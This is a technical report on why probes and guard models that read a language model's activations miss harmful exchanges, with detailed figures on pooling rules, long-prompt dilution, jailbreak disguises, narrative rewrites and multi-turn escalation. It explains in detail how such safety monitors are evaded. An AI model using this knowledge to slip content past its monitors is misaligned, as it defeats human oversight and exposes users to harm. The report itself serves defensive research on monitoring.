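# False negatives in language models' internal risk estimators

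## What a risk estimator is and what counts as a miss

A risk estimator is a learned classifier that scores how likely an exchange between a user and a language model is to be harmful, or to become so. This report focuses on estimators that read the model's internal computations and not only its words. Google runs such estimators in its Gemini models (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*), and Anthropic has tried one on live traffic to its Claude models (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). A harmful exchange that the estimator scores as safe is a false negative, or miss. Misses matter because the score often determines whether any further protection runs.

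### From prompt to answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Software first splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, each layer consists of many small processing units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. Most current models are transformers, which use an attention mechanism to adjust each token's numbers based on other tokens in the text, so the list for "bank" differs depending on whether it follows "river" or "savings".

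The model's activations are the intermediate numbers that its layers compute. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a classifier that reads them adds very little computation.

Developers train such a model in two main stages. Pre-training on a very large amount of text produces a base model with broad knowledge, some of it dangerous. Post-training then shapes its behavior. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests. This safety training gives the model a tendency to refuse, but no rule in its code forbids an answer.

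The tendency fails fairly often. In *International AI Safety Report*, an update on technical safeguards, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) estimate that skilled attackers given ten tries succeed about half the time against models released up to July 2025. Models also sometimes comply with harmful requests when no one is attacking them. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) gave Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and drew eight answers to each. The model complied at least once on 60 of the requests.

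Developers therefore surround the model with other components. In a chat product, for example, filters may check the model's inputs and outputs. Bengio and colleagues call the general strategy defence in depth. Each layer misses some problems, but developers hope that another layer will catch them.

### Probes and guard models

A classifier on top of a language model can read either the text of an exchange or the model's activations. A guard model is a separate language model that reads the text and labels it safe or harmful. A probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's activations, usually without changing the model. Some designs attach the classifier to the model as an extra output, or head, which is much the same as a probe for the purposes of this report.

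*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026), a recent guard model from Reflection AI, takes a user's request, with or without the assistant's response, and returns a score for each of the 14 categories of harm in its policy. Other guard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, read a written policy along with the conversation and generate a verdict. *Iris Content Guard* computes its scores with small heads that read its own activations. It still counts as a guard model because those activations do not come from the model it protects.

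The main attraction of probes is that they need little computation. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a second model of similar ability could double the cost. Cunningham and colleagues report that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A probe can also score each token while the model is still generating its answer. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, acknowledge that guard models can be precise and can inspect finished text before the user sees it, but frequent calls to a second model add expense and delay.

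Probes and guard models also miss different things. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares a probe with the guard model Llama Guard at settings where each flagged between 3% and 4% of harmless inputs. The probe's detection rate was about 31 percentage points higher on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. But on a set of plainly harmful conversational requests, Llama Guard caught 97.4% and the probe caught 64.7%. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. A guard model's miss rate is therefore weak evidence about a probe's. Some evidence in later sections comes from guard models and is labeled as such.

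### The chain from activations to output

An estimator does nothing to an answer by itself. It affects the output through a chain of steps:

1. The language model processes the exchange and computes activations for each token.
2. The risk estimator reads some of those activations and turns them into a score, typically between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more likely harm.
3. The estimator compares the score with a threshold that the operator chose beforehand, and flags the exchange if the score is higher.
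4. A gate, the rule that connects the score to the rest of the system, decides whether a safeguard runs.
5. If the safeguard runs, it can refuse the request, pass the exchange to a guard model for a second look, or switch the language model to a safer way of choosing tokens.
6. The user receives the output, whether or not a safeguard has altered it.

An exchange's pathway is the course it takes through these steps. A pathway is high-risk if it would end in harmful output without intervention. In some systems the safeguard at step 5 is itself a classifier. Such a system is a cascade, in which a first stage that uses little compute determines what reaches a second stage that uses more.

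The system loses much information when it reduces the activations for a long conversation, which may run to many millions of numbers, to a single score and then to a yes-or-no flag. If the estimator scores each token as it arrives, the system gets repeated chances to catch the same exchange, even if the opening request scores low. If the score stays low throughout, the later safeguards may not run.

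### The four outcomes

Once the threshold turns the score into a yes or a no, there are four possible outcomes, which statisticians list in a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Estimator flags it | Estimator does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchange | True positive (a catch) | False negative (a miss) |
| Harmless exchange | False positive (a false alarm) | True negative |

Three rates follow from the counts in the table:

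- Recall = true positives ÷ all harmful exchanges
- Miss rate = false negatives ÷ all harmful exchanges = 1 − recall
- False-positive rate = false positives ÷ all harmless exchanges

The miss rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the estimator fails to flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. An estimator can therefore do well on one and poorly on the other. For example, an estimator that flags everything has a miss rate of zero but a false-positive rate of 100%.

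Using the table requires knowing which exchanges are harmful. In practice, this means relying on labels, which can be disputed. Ovalle and colleagues had a jury of language models label about 60,000 of their guard model's training records, then compared a sample of those labels with the majority view of three human annotators. The two agreed on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Some apparent misses on such data will be disagreements about the label.

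The miss rate also depends on the unit being counted. Alfano and colleagues divide long conversations into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and report that their probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks, so it missed about 7%. The share of harmful conversations that got through entirely is a different quantity, because one conversation may contain several harmful chunks and a single flag can be enough to interrupt it.

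### From a miss to a harm

A miss does not always lead to harm, because the model may still refuse. Karne says a request "leaks" if the monitor misses it and the model answers it. Even a leak can be harmless if the answer is useless or wrong. Karne looked at 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. Two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of them (86%).

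Multiplying the miss rate by the rate at which the model answers gives a sound estimate of leaks only if the estimator and the model fail independently, and Karne's results show that they do not. With the 647 requests in their most indirect wording, the model answered 340 and refused 307. A simple probe, set to flag 1% of ordinary chat prompts, caught 67% of the refused requests but only 21% of the answered ones. The probe therefore missed about 370 requests, and the model answered about 270 of these. If the failures had been independent, there would have been fewer than 200 leaks.

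The attack success rate covers the whole chain. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks that a judge, human or automated, deems successful in drawing out undesirable behaviour. It can be low even when the estimator's miss rate is high, if the model refuses most attacks unaided. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks by an automated red-teaming agent, a program that hunts for inputs on which a system fails, against Reflection AI's model Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of attempts succeeded. With the probe, 0.56% both succeeded and went unflagged. That figure is low partly because more than nine in ten attempts failed even without the probe, which missed about 7% of the successful ones. The attacking agent had received no feedback from the probe, so the test is weak evidence of how the probe would perform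 against an attacker who adapts to it.

An attack success rate also depends heavily on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated evaluators the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under one kind of attack. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Some evaluators count any response that is not a refusal as a success, while others require content that could plausibly do damage. One evaluator put the older model's rate at more than twice the newer one's, and another found the reverse. A human annotator's labels showed little difference between the two models.

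A reported rate also depends on how many attempts count as one attack. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same underlying quantity and measure it validly. The figure of one half from Bengio and colleagues is based on ten attempts per attack, while Beam's 8.27% counts single attempts, so comparing them would not show which model is safer.

### A worked example

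Harmful requests are a small part of ordinary traffic, which changes what an estimator's error rates mean in practice. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 1 in 10,000 of them harmful, and its estimator has a miss rate of 7% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

There are then 1,000 harmful requests. The estimator catches 930 and misses 70. Of the 9,999,000 harmless requests it flags 0.05%, or about 5,000. Now let harmful requests be ten times rarer, with the estimator unchanged:

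| Among 10 million requests | 1 in 10,000 harmful | 1 in 100,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 100 |
| Caught | 930 | 93 |
| Missed | 70 | 7 |
| Harmless but flagged | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 16% | about 2% |

The number of misses falls tenfold, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all the traffic was already harmless. About one in six flagged requests would be harmful in the first case, and about one in 55 in the second. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect any of this. An estimator that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time in the first case, even though its miss rate would be 100%.

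Misses are also hard to find afterwards. In the first case, 70 of the nearly 10 million unflagged requests are misses, so an operator reading unflagged requests at random would have to read about 143,000 on average to find one. In the second case, the operator would have to read about 1.4 million.

The two error rates in the example come from different systems, and the combination is better than either system achieved. The 7% is the share of harmful chunks that Alfano and colleagues' probe missed, at a setting where it also flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations in the same test. At that false-positive rate, the service would wrongly flag about 540,000 requests instead of 5,000. Those conversations came from a demanding test set. On ordinary coding sessions, the same setting flagged 0.56%, which would mean about 56,000 wrongly flagged requests.

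The 0.05% is the share of all queries that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged during a month of live traffic. It includes any correct flags, so the false-positive rate on that traffic can hardly have been higher. The figure is the combined result of two stages, the first of which was a probe that passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier.

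## How a risk score is computed from a model's activations

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, computes 8,192 activations per token at each of its 80 layers, so an exchange of 1,000 tokens produces about 655 million. The designer of a risk estimator chooses which activations to read, how to score each token, how to combine the token scores and which mistakes to penalize in training. These choices affect which harmful exchanges the estimator misses. For example, some designs catch most attacks in short prompts but miss nearly all of them in long ones.

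### Choosing which activations to read

Many probes read a single layer near the middle of the model, which developers usually pick by testing several. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize exchanges that could lead to significant harm, including ordinary ones such as requests for medical advice. They compared layers by cross-validation, repeatedly training on most of the examples and testing on the rest, and used layer 31. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 and then fell slowly.

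A probe can also read several layers at once. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list per token. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers tried to obtain dangerous information, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attack success rate was about 1.4% when the probe read all layers, and higher for every version that read fewer. These rates may be somewhat too low, because they counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer.

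In *AISA*, Song, Xie and Yin (2026) trained linear probes at 15 positions inside each layer of a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers had fine-tuned it without safety constraints. Probes at most positions were at least as accurate as the guard models previously tested on the same benchmark. Accuracy was highest at certain attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention mechanism, but heads varied so much that averaging over all of them gave the lowest accuracy of any position.

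AISA ranks the heads by their accuracy on validation data, reads the best 16 at the last token of the prompt and averages their probabilities. Song and colleagues chose the last token because the heads' predictions tended to converge there, just before the model began its answer. The score depends only on the prompt, so it cannot reflect harm that first appears in the answer.

### Scoring one token

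The simplest estimator is a linear probe. Write xₜ for the activations at token t. The probe has a learned weight for each number in xₜ and one further learned constant, b. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results:

sₜ = w·xₜ + b

The raw score sₜ, called a logit, can be any number. The sigmoid function converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

pₜ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−sₜ))

The sigmoid function converts a logit of 0 to a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 to 0.88 and a logit of −2 to 0.12. The score for one token can depend on much of the preceding text because attention has already mixed information from earlier tokens into that token's activations.

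A linear probe can only add up evidence, so it cannot represent a rule under which two features are harmless separately but dangerous together. Some designs, including Kramár and colleagues' attention-based probes for Gemini, therefore pass xₜ through a small neural network first and score the resulting features. The network makes the probe more flexible but adds parameters to fit.

### Combining the token scores

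An exchange of n tokens has n token scores, s₁ to sₙ. To give the whole exchange a single score, the estimator needs a rule for combining them, called pooling or aggregation.

| Method | Score for the exchange |
|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ |
| Mean pooling | (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n |
| Attention pooling | (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ) ÷ (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ), where aₜ = e^(q·xₜ) |
| Maximum over tokens | the largest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ |
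| Maximum of rolling means | the largest value of (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sᵢ₊ₖ₋₁) ÷ k over all starting points i |

Attention pooling uses a second list of learned weights, q, to determine how much each token counts. A probe may have several attention heads, each with its own weights, and add their results. Rolling-mean pooling averages the scores in every window of k consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

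The best pooling rule depends on where in the text the evidence lies. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, mean and attention pooling did best overall, and using only the last token did consistently poorly. They think this is because recognizing a high-stakes situation often requires the whole conversation. Maximum pooling did almost as well on a set of medical dialogues, where particular words may have been enough. EleutherAI's post *attention probes* also found that no rule was best on every dataset. Mean pooling did better than the last token on one family of datasets and worse on another.

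### What the estimator learns from

The developer fits the weights on exchanges that carry a label y, equal to 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The usual measure of error is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −y × log(p) − (1 − y) × log(1 − p)

For a harmful exchange, only the first term of the loss applies. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident misses produce a large loss. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the examples.

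A probe's error also depends somewhat on the random seed used in training. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the version with the lowest validation error, which typically reduced the weighted test error by only 0.003. The choice of architecture mattered far more, with a median error of 0.025 for the best design and 0.064 for a mean-pooled linear probe.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

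A streaming estimator, which scores each token as it arrives, often has to learn from labels that describe the entire exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. The model's activations over the shared opening are identical, but the label is 1 for the dangerous exchange and 0 for the other.

If the loss counts every token equally, the two examples together contribute −log(p) − log(1 − p) at each token of the opening. This sum is smallest at p = 0.5, so training would push the probe toward a score of 0.5 for ordinary text. The operator would then get many false alarms or have to raise the threshold, which would cause more misses. The score needs to stay low during a harmless opening and rise when the harm begins.

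Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to training to achieve this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026. They first smoothed the logits, replacing each one with the average over the latest 16 tokens:

s̄ₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16

Smoothing prevents a single token with an unusually high score from flagging the exchange by itself. It relies on harm leaving evidence across many consecutive tokens, as the researchers expect, so it would weaken the signal from a harmful passage much shorter than 16 tokens.

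They also weighted the loss toward the tokens with the highest smoothed logits. The weight of token t is

wₜ = e^(s̄ₜ/τ) ÷ (the sum of e^(s̄/τ) over all scored tokens)

and the loss for the exchange is the weighted sum of the cross-entropy losses at the individual tokens. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates. Near zero, almost all of it falls on the highest-scoring token, while a very large τ spreads it evenly. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

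For example, if four positions have smoothed logits of −4, −4, −4 and 3, and τ = 1, the last position receives 99.7% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the three low scores add little to the loss, which is about 0.06. With equal weights the loss would be about 3.0, and training would push up the scores at the first three positions. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is about 3.0, compared with 0.8 under equal weights. This larger penalty for a single high score suits a streaming system, where one false flag can block the rest of an answer.

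If all the smoothed logits are low in a harmful exchange, the weights are fairly even and the loss is large, so training still pushes the scores up. The method therefore avoids penalizing low scores before the harm appears, but still penalizes a probe that scores the whole exchange as safe.

In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, mₜ = α × sₜ + (1 − α) × mₜ₋₁, where α is between 0 and 1. Recent tokens count most, and the system stores only one number between tokens. In tests, attacks succeeded most often against the probe trained with neither smoothing nor the weighted loss. Adding either one lowered the success rate, and adding both lowered it most. But the researchers cut off the test exchanges at 20,000 tokens, which is short compared with the longest prompts that current models accept.

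### How a long prompt hides a short harmful passage

Text length affects the risk score under some pooling rules because every harmless token contributes to the result. In this invented example, each harmless token has a logit of −2, and a harmful passage consists of 20 consecutive tokens with a logit of 4. Attention pooling gives each token in the harmful passage 1,000 times the weight of a harmless token. The rolling means use ten-token windows.

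| Prompt | Mean | Attention | Maximum | Rolling means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens, 20 of them harmful | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 tokens, 20 of them harmful | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 million tokens, 20 of them harmful | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 million tokens, all harmless, one stray logit of 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

The mean fails by the time the prompt reaches 1,000 tokens. Its logit is then (20 × 4 − 980 × 2) ÷ 1,000 = −1.88, barely above the −2 of a harmless prompt. Attention pooling works on longer prompts because it gives the harmful passage a combined weight of 20,000, but in the longest prompt the harmless tokens have a combined weight of nearly a million. Lowering the threshold would help little, since the scores of harmless prompts could easily vary by more than the small difference the harmful passage makes.

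Adding harmless tokens cannot lower the maximum score, but each additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million has a stray high score, and these errors are independent, a 1,000-token prompt has about a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a million-token prompt has about a 63% chance. Rolling means are a compromise, because they preserve the high score of a harmful passage that fills the window but average a single stray score with its neighbors.

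### Google DeepMind's test on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026, using probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They made long harmful test prompts by combining a harmful request with large amounts of code, and made harmless ones from ordinary coding requests in a similar way. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained all the probes in the table below only on short prompts and set the thresholds on data that contained no long ones.

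| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention pooling | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Rolling means with attention (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Trained with attention, used with a maximum | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |

On short prompts, the four designs differed by only about five percentage points, so a developer who tested only those would have had little warning of the failures on long prompts. There, the mean-pooled linear probe missed nearly all attacks and the attention probe missed about seven in eight. Both were nearly perfect on harmless long prompts, but this doesn't show that they work, since a probe that rarely flags any long prompt will also produce few false alarms.

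The selected probe first passes each token's activations through a small neural network. It then calculates an attention-weighted average over every rolling window of ten tokens. The highest average determines the score, so harmless code elsewhere in the prompt cannot dilute a window that contains the attack.

Replacing attention pooling with a hard maximum after training eliminated the misses on long attacks, but the probe then flagged 43.97% of the harmless long prompts. This false-positive rate depends on how the developer trains the probe. When the researchers also used the maximum during training, one version missed 0.4% of the long attacks and flagged 7.76% of the harmless prompts. Another version, trained with rolling windows and used with a maximum, missed 1.73% of the attacks and flagged 1.85% of the harmless prompts. Its overall error was slightly lower than the selected probe's,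 but the researchers did not choose it because the uncertainty was much larger.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a rule from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. The rule uses a linear probe trained with mean pooling, and scores new text by the highest value of an exponential moving average of the probe's outputs. It missed 1.73% of the long attacks but flagged 13.55% of the harmless long prompts. With suitable pooling, a simple linear probe can therefore detect a short attack in a long prompt, but this one raised about eleven times as many false alarms as the selected design.

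Classifiers that read the text instead of the activations also miss long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 6.06% of them, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.41%. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.34%, so suitable data can make up for a weakness in the pooling rule, though training then takes much more resources. Neither approach solves the problem of disguised requests, which caused many misses even in short prompts.

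### A probe that carries information forward

Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano and colleagues described in November 2026, replaces fixed pooling with a small memory. The probe monitors the company's model Beam for cyber misuse. At each token, it takes the 5,120 numbers entering one of the model's middle layers, puts them on a common scale and compresses them to 64 features. A recurrent network then updates the memory, a list of 128 numbers called its state, and the probe calculates the risk score from it. The probe has about 350,000 parameters.

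The recurrent network is a minGRU, a simplified form of an older design for processing sequences. Its update has the form

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + gₜ × cₜ

where hₜ₋₁ is the previous state and cₜ is a candidate for the new one, calculated from the current token's features. The mixing weights gₜ, between 0 and 1, also depend on the current token. Where a weight is near 0, the old information stays, and where it is near 1, the new information replaces it. The probe can therefore retain evidence from earlier in a conversation without storing every token, and the work per token does not grow with the conversation's length.

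The researchers also changed the labels. Their conversations are long records of an AI agent's work, including its reasoning and use of software tools. A language model divided each record into chunks and classified each one separately by working through a series of policy questions. If different plausible answers led to different labels, the chunk was left unlabeled and served only as context. The training set contained just over a million labeled chunks, about 234,000 of them harmful.

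The training loss resembles the one from Cunningham and colleagues, but it calculates the weights within each chunk. At least some tokens in a harmful chunk should score high, and every token in a harmless chunk should score low, so the score can rise on a harmful request and fall if the model refuses. A chunk can include the reasoning that leads to a harmful action, so an alert during that reasoning counts as correct.

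Alfano and colleagues trained matched probes on labels for chunks and on labels for whole conversations. They scored detection at false-positive rates up to 10%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At one training setting, probes trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 at locating harmful requests and 0.863 at locating harmful assistance, compared with 0.641 and 0.614 for probes trained on conversation labels. But the probes trained on conversation labels were slightly better at identifying which conversations contained harm, at 0.958 against 0.947.

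Alfano and colleagues set each monitor to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in the validation data. At that setting, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, an open model which they prompted to act as a text monitor, detected 72.7%. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, 10.83% against 7.21%, so the 20-point gap overstates its advantage at equal false-positive rates. The probe still scored higher on the measure that covers a range of false-positive rates, 0.884 against 0.781.

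Part of the probe's lead over Kimi K3 probably comes from specialization. The probe was trained on a large set of cyber examples labeled by the same process that graded the test, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow. The gap nearly closed when the researchers counted whole conversations instead of chunks, with the probe flagging 94.1% of the harmful conversations and Kimi K3 flagging 92.6%. On isolated cyber requests, Kimi K3 and the other two text monitors in the study did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

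Memory made a clearer difference. With the same training data, a probe that scored each token separately reached 0.835 on the chunk measure, and one with attention pooling reached 0.786. The recurrent probe and the token-by-token probe did about equally well after 10,000 training chunks, but the recurrent probe gained more from additional data.

A probe that detects harmful chunks well can still flag a conversation late. In 1,865 of the 2,828 harmful test conversations, the probe raised its first flag during or before the first harmful chunk. In another 795 (28%), the first flag came later, and the remaining 168 were never flagged. A late flag may still prevent further harm, but the user could already have received the first harmful passage.

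### Predicting how a partial response will end

The probes so far estimate whether harmful content is present, in the prompt or in what the model has written. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, published in August, estimate whether it will appear later. Their target after k tokens of an answer is

Cₖ = the probability that the full response will be unsafe, given the prompt and the first k tokens

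The correct score for a harmless opening depends on the estimator. If half of the possible continuations are unsafe, ProbGuard should give the opening 0.5, but the streaming probe of Cunningham and colleagues should give it a low score until the harm begins. A low score on such an opening is therefore a miss for ProbGuard but not for the streaming probe.

To create training targets, Huang and colleagues stopped a model after a few tokens and had it finish the response 16 times. A trained judge model marked each completed response as safe or unsafe, and the fraction marked unsafe became the target. If four of the 16 were unsafe, the target was 0.25. They then trained ProbGuard with cross-entropy, using this fraction in place of a yes-or-no label.

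ProbGuard is a separate language model that does not read activations. It receives the prompt and, for each step of the answer, the 50 most likely next tokens with their probabilities. These include tokens that the model it protects nearly chose but that do not appear in the finished text. Unlike a probe, ProbGuard can work across models whose activations have different formats. Huang and colleagues tested it on models from three families.

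The predictions were close to the sampled targets. On one dataset with the model Qwen3-8B, the average squared error after ten tokens was 0.014, compared with 0.115 for the best of 13 alternatives. Many of those alternatives were built to judge text already written, so the comparison favors a system trained to forecast. A version that was given the same target but used Qwen3-8B's activations as input had an error of 0.089, so in this experiment the activations were less useful than the output probabilities.

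ProbGuard also stopped most attacks when it judged only the first ten tokens. Across six jailbreak methods and two sets of harmful prompts, it reduced the average attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from about 46% to 0.75%. The guard model Llama Guard 3 reduced it to 2.42%. These tests used only harmful prompts, so they do not measure how often ProbGuard would interrupt harmless answers.

Sampling limits what ProbGuard can learn about rare harms. Computing the training targets from 16 continuations instead of 128 switches 3.6% of cases between safe and unsafe. If only one in 100 continuations of an opening is unsafe, all 16 samples will be safe about 85% of the time. The training target will then be zero, even though some users would receive a harmful answer.

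## Why dangerous requests can receive low scores

Better pooling helps when many low-scoring tokens dilute a few high-scoring ones, as in very long prompts. It cannot help if the important tokens score low, or if tokens in harmless prompts score just as high. Both problems appear when attackers disguise their requests.

### Disguised requests

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) studied probes that read a model's activations only at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. The design follows SafeSwitch, which uses such a probe to control whether a refusal mechanism runs. Doda used the released SafeSwitch probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained similar ones for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. Their training data consisted of plainly worded harmful requests and harmless prompts, with no jailbreaks.

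Doda next tested the probes on new harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside jailbreak templates, which surround a request with role play, obfuscation or special instructions. The harmless test prompts came from XSTest, a set of safe requests that look dangerous.

| Share of prompts | Llama | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Disguised requests caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
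| Harmless prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes also caught at least 96% of the plain requests in two other test sets, so unfamiliar subject matter does not explain the drop. Lowering the threshold would catch more disguised requests, but the probes already flagged between 23% and 36% of the harmless prompts.

Each probe first compresses the activations to 64 numbers, which might discard evidence that a request is dangerous, so Doda trained wider versions. With 1,024 numbers, detection of disguised requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama and from 86.9% to 87.6% on Mistral, but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo. The wider probes were trained on the same plain requests, which included no examples of how a disguise changes the activations.

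### What the probe does not read

The activations at the last token are a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The probe compresses them to 64 numbers, so it responds only to differences within a 64-dimensional slice of that space. Two prompts whose activations differ only outside that slice get the same score.

Doda took the average activations of the missed jailbreaks and subtracted the average for harmless training prompts. The result, d, is the direction that separates the two groups. The share of it that the probe can read is

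visible share = (length of the part of d inside the slice)² ÷ (length of d)²

The probe captured 3.5% of the difference on Llama, 2.4% on Mistral and 3.2% on OLMo.

These figures are less damning than they sound. A random direction would have a visible share of about 1.6% (64 ÷ 4,096). The probes had learned to detect the direction that separates plain harmful requests from harmless ones, and even its visible share was only 9.0% to 12.6%. The comparison with that direction is more informative, because the missed jailbreaks' direction was only a fifth to two fifths as visible.

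Doda also compared the jailbreaks that the probes caught with those they missed. Inside the slice, the direction separating the two groups was similar to the direction separating plain harmful requests from harmless ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.78 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Doda concludes that the probe catches a disguised request if its last token still resembles that of a plain harmful request, and misses the request if the disguise has moved that token away. But some of this similarity is built in, because the probe's scores determined which jailbreaks counted as caught.

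### Evidence at earlier tokens

Doda next ran the same probes at every token of the prompt. Software found the original request word for word in 87 of the 250 disguised prompts missed on Llama, 65 of 118 on Mistral and 127 of 328 on OLMo. In all of these, the probe's score was high somewhere in the request and low at the last token. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, and the score at the last token averaged 0.174. When the request was plain, the score usually stayed high to the end.

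Taking the probe's highest score across all tokens caught every disguised request in Doda's test, but it also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. On Llama, the highest score in a harmless prompt averaged 0.998, the same as in the disguised requests. A high score at an earlier token is therefore weak evidence that the probe detected danger there. The probe was trained only on activations at the last token, so its scores elsewhere may mean little.

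A fairer way to look for earlier evidence is to train a classifier on all the tokens. Doda first reduced each token's activations to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Doda then fitted two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful requests and one to harmless prompts. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as moving between a small number of unobserved states, in this case two, each of which tends to produce its own range of activations. For a prompt of T tokens, the score is

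score = [log p(activations under the harmful model) − log p(activations under the harmless model)] ÷ T

A higher score means the sequence fits the harmful model better, and dividing by T keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long. Doda chose the threshold using only the training data, which contained no jailbreaks.

This trajectory model caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks missed on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo. It flagged 9.5%, 15.0% and 6.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts on the three models, respectively, fewer than the last-token probes did. A classifier trained on plain examples could therefore separate most of these disguised requests from the harmless test prompts, provided that it used the whole sequence.

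Doda nevertheless calls the work "diagnostic rather than a deployed defense". The trajectory model still raises false alarms, and Doda leaves tests against adaptive attackers and length-controlled jailbreaks to future work. The completed tests included no harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, so the trajectory model may partly be detecting the templates. If so, it would miss a disguise written from scratch.

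Probes that read every token can still miss requests in new disguises. Kramár and colleagues disguised cyberattack requests with publicly known jailbreak methods, and the probe they selected for Gemini missed 2.41% of them. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as part of a narrative, and the same probe missed 42.46%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the rewritten attacks, missed 20.65%. Developers can train the probe on disguised requests, but attackers may then find other disguises.

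### Harm that builds up over several turns

Some conversations begin with ordinary questions and become harmful only gradually. Kramár and colleagues generated synthetic conversations that start with harmless or ambiguous cybersecurity questions and end with explicitly malicious ones. For comparison, they generated similar conversations that never turn malicious.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
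|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 13.69% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Attention pooling | 9.98% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Rolling means with attention (selected) | 8.58% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Trained with attention, used with a maximum | 8.35% | 2.70% | 70.49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.58% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

Pooling also makes a large difference for multi-turn attacks, but it does not solve the problem. The selected probe caught nearly all the attacks hidden in very long prompts but missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. The version with a hard maximum caught nearly all of these multi-turn attacks, but only because it flagged most multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, harmless or not.

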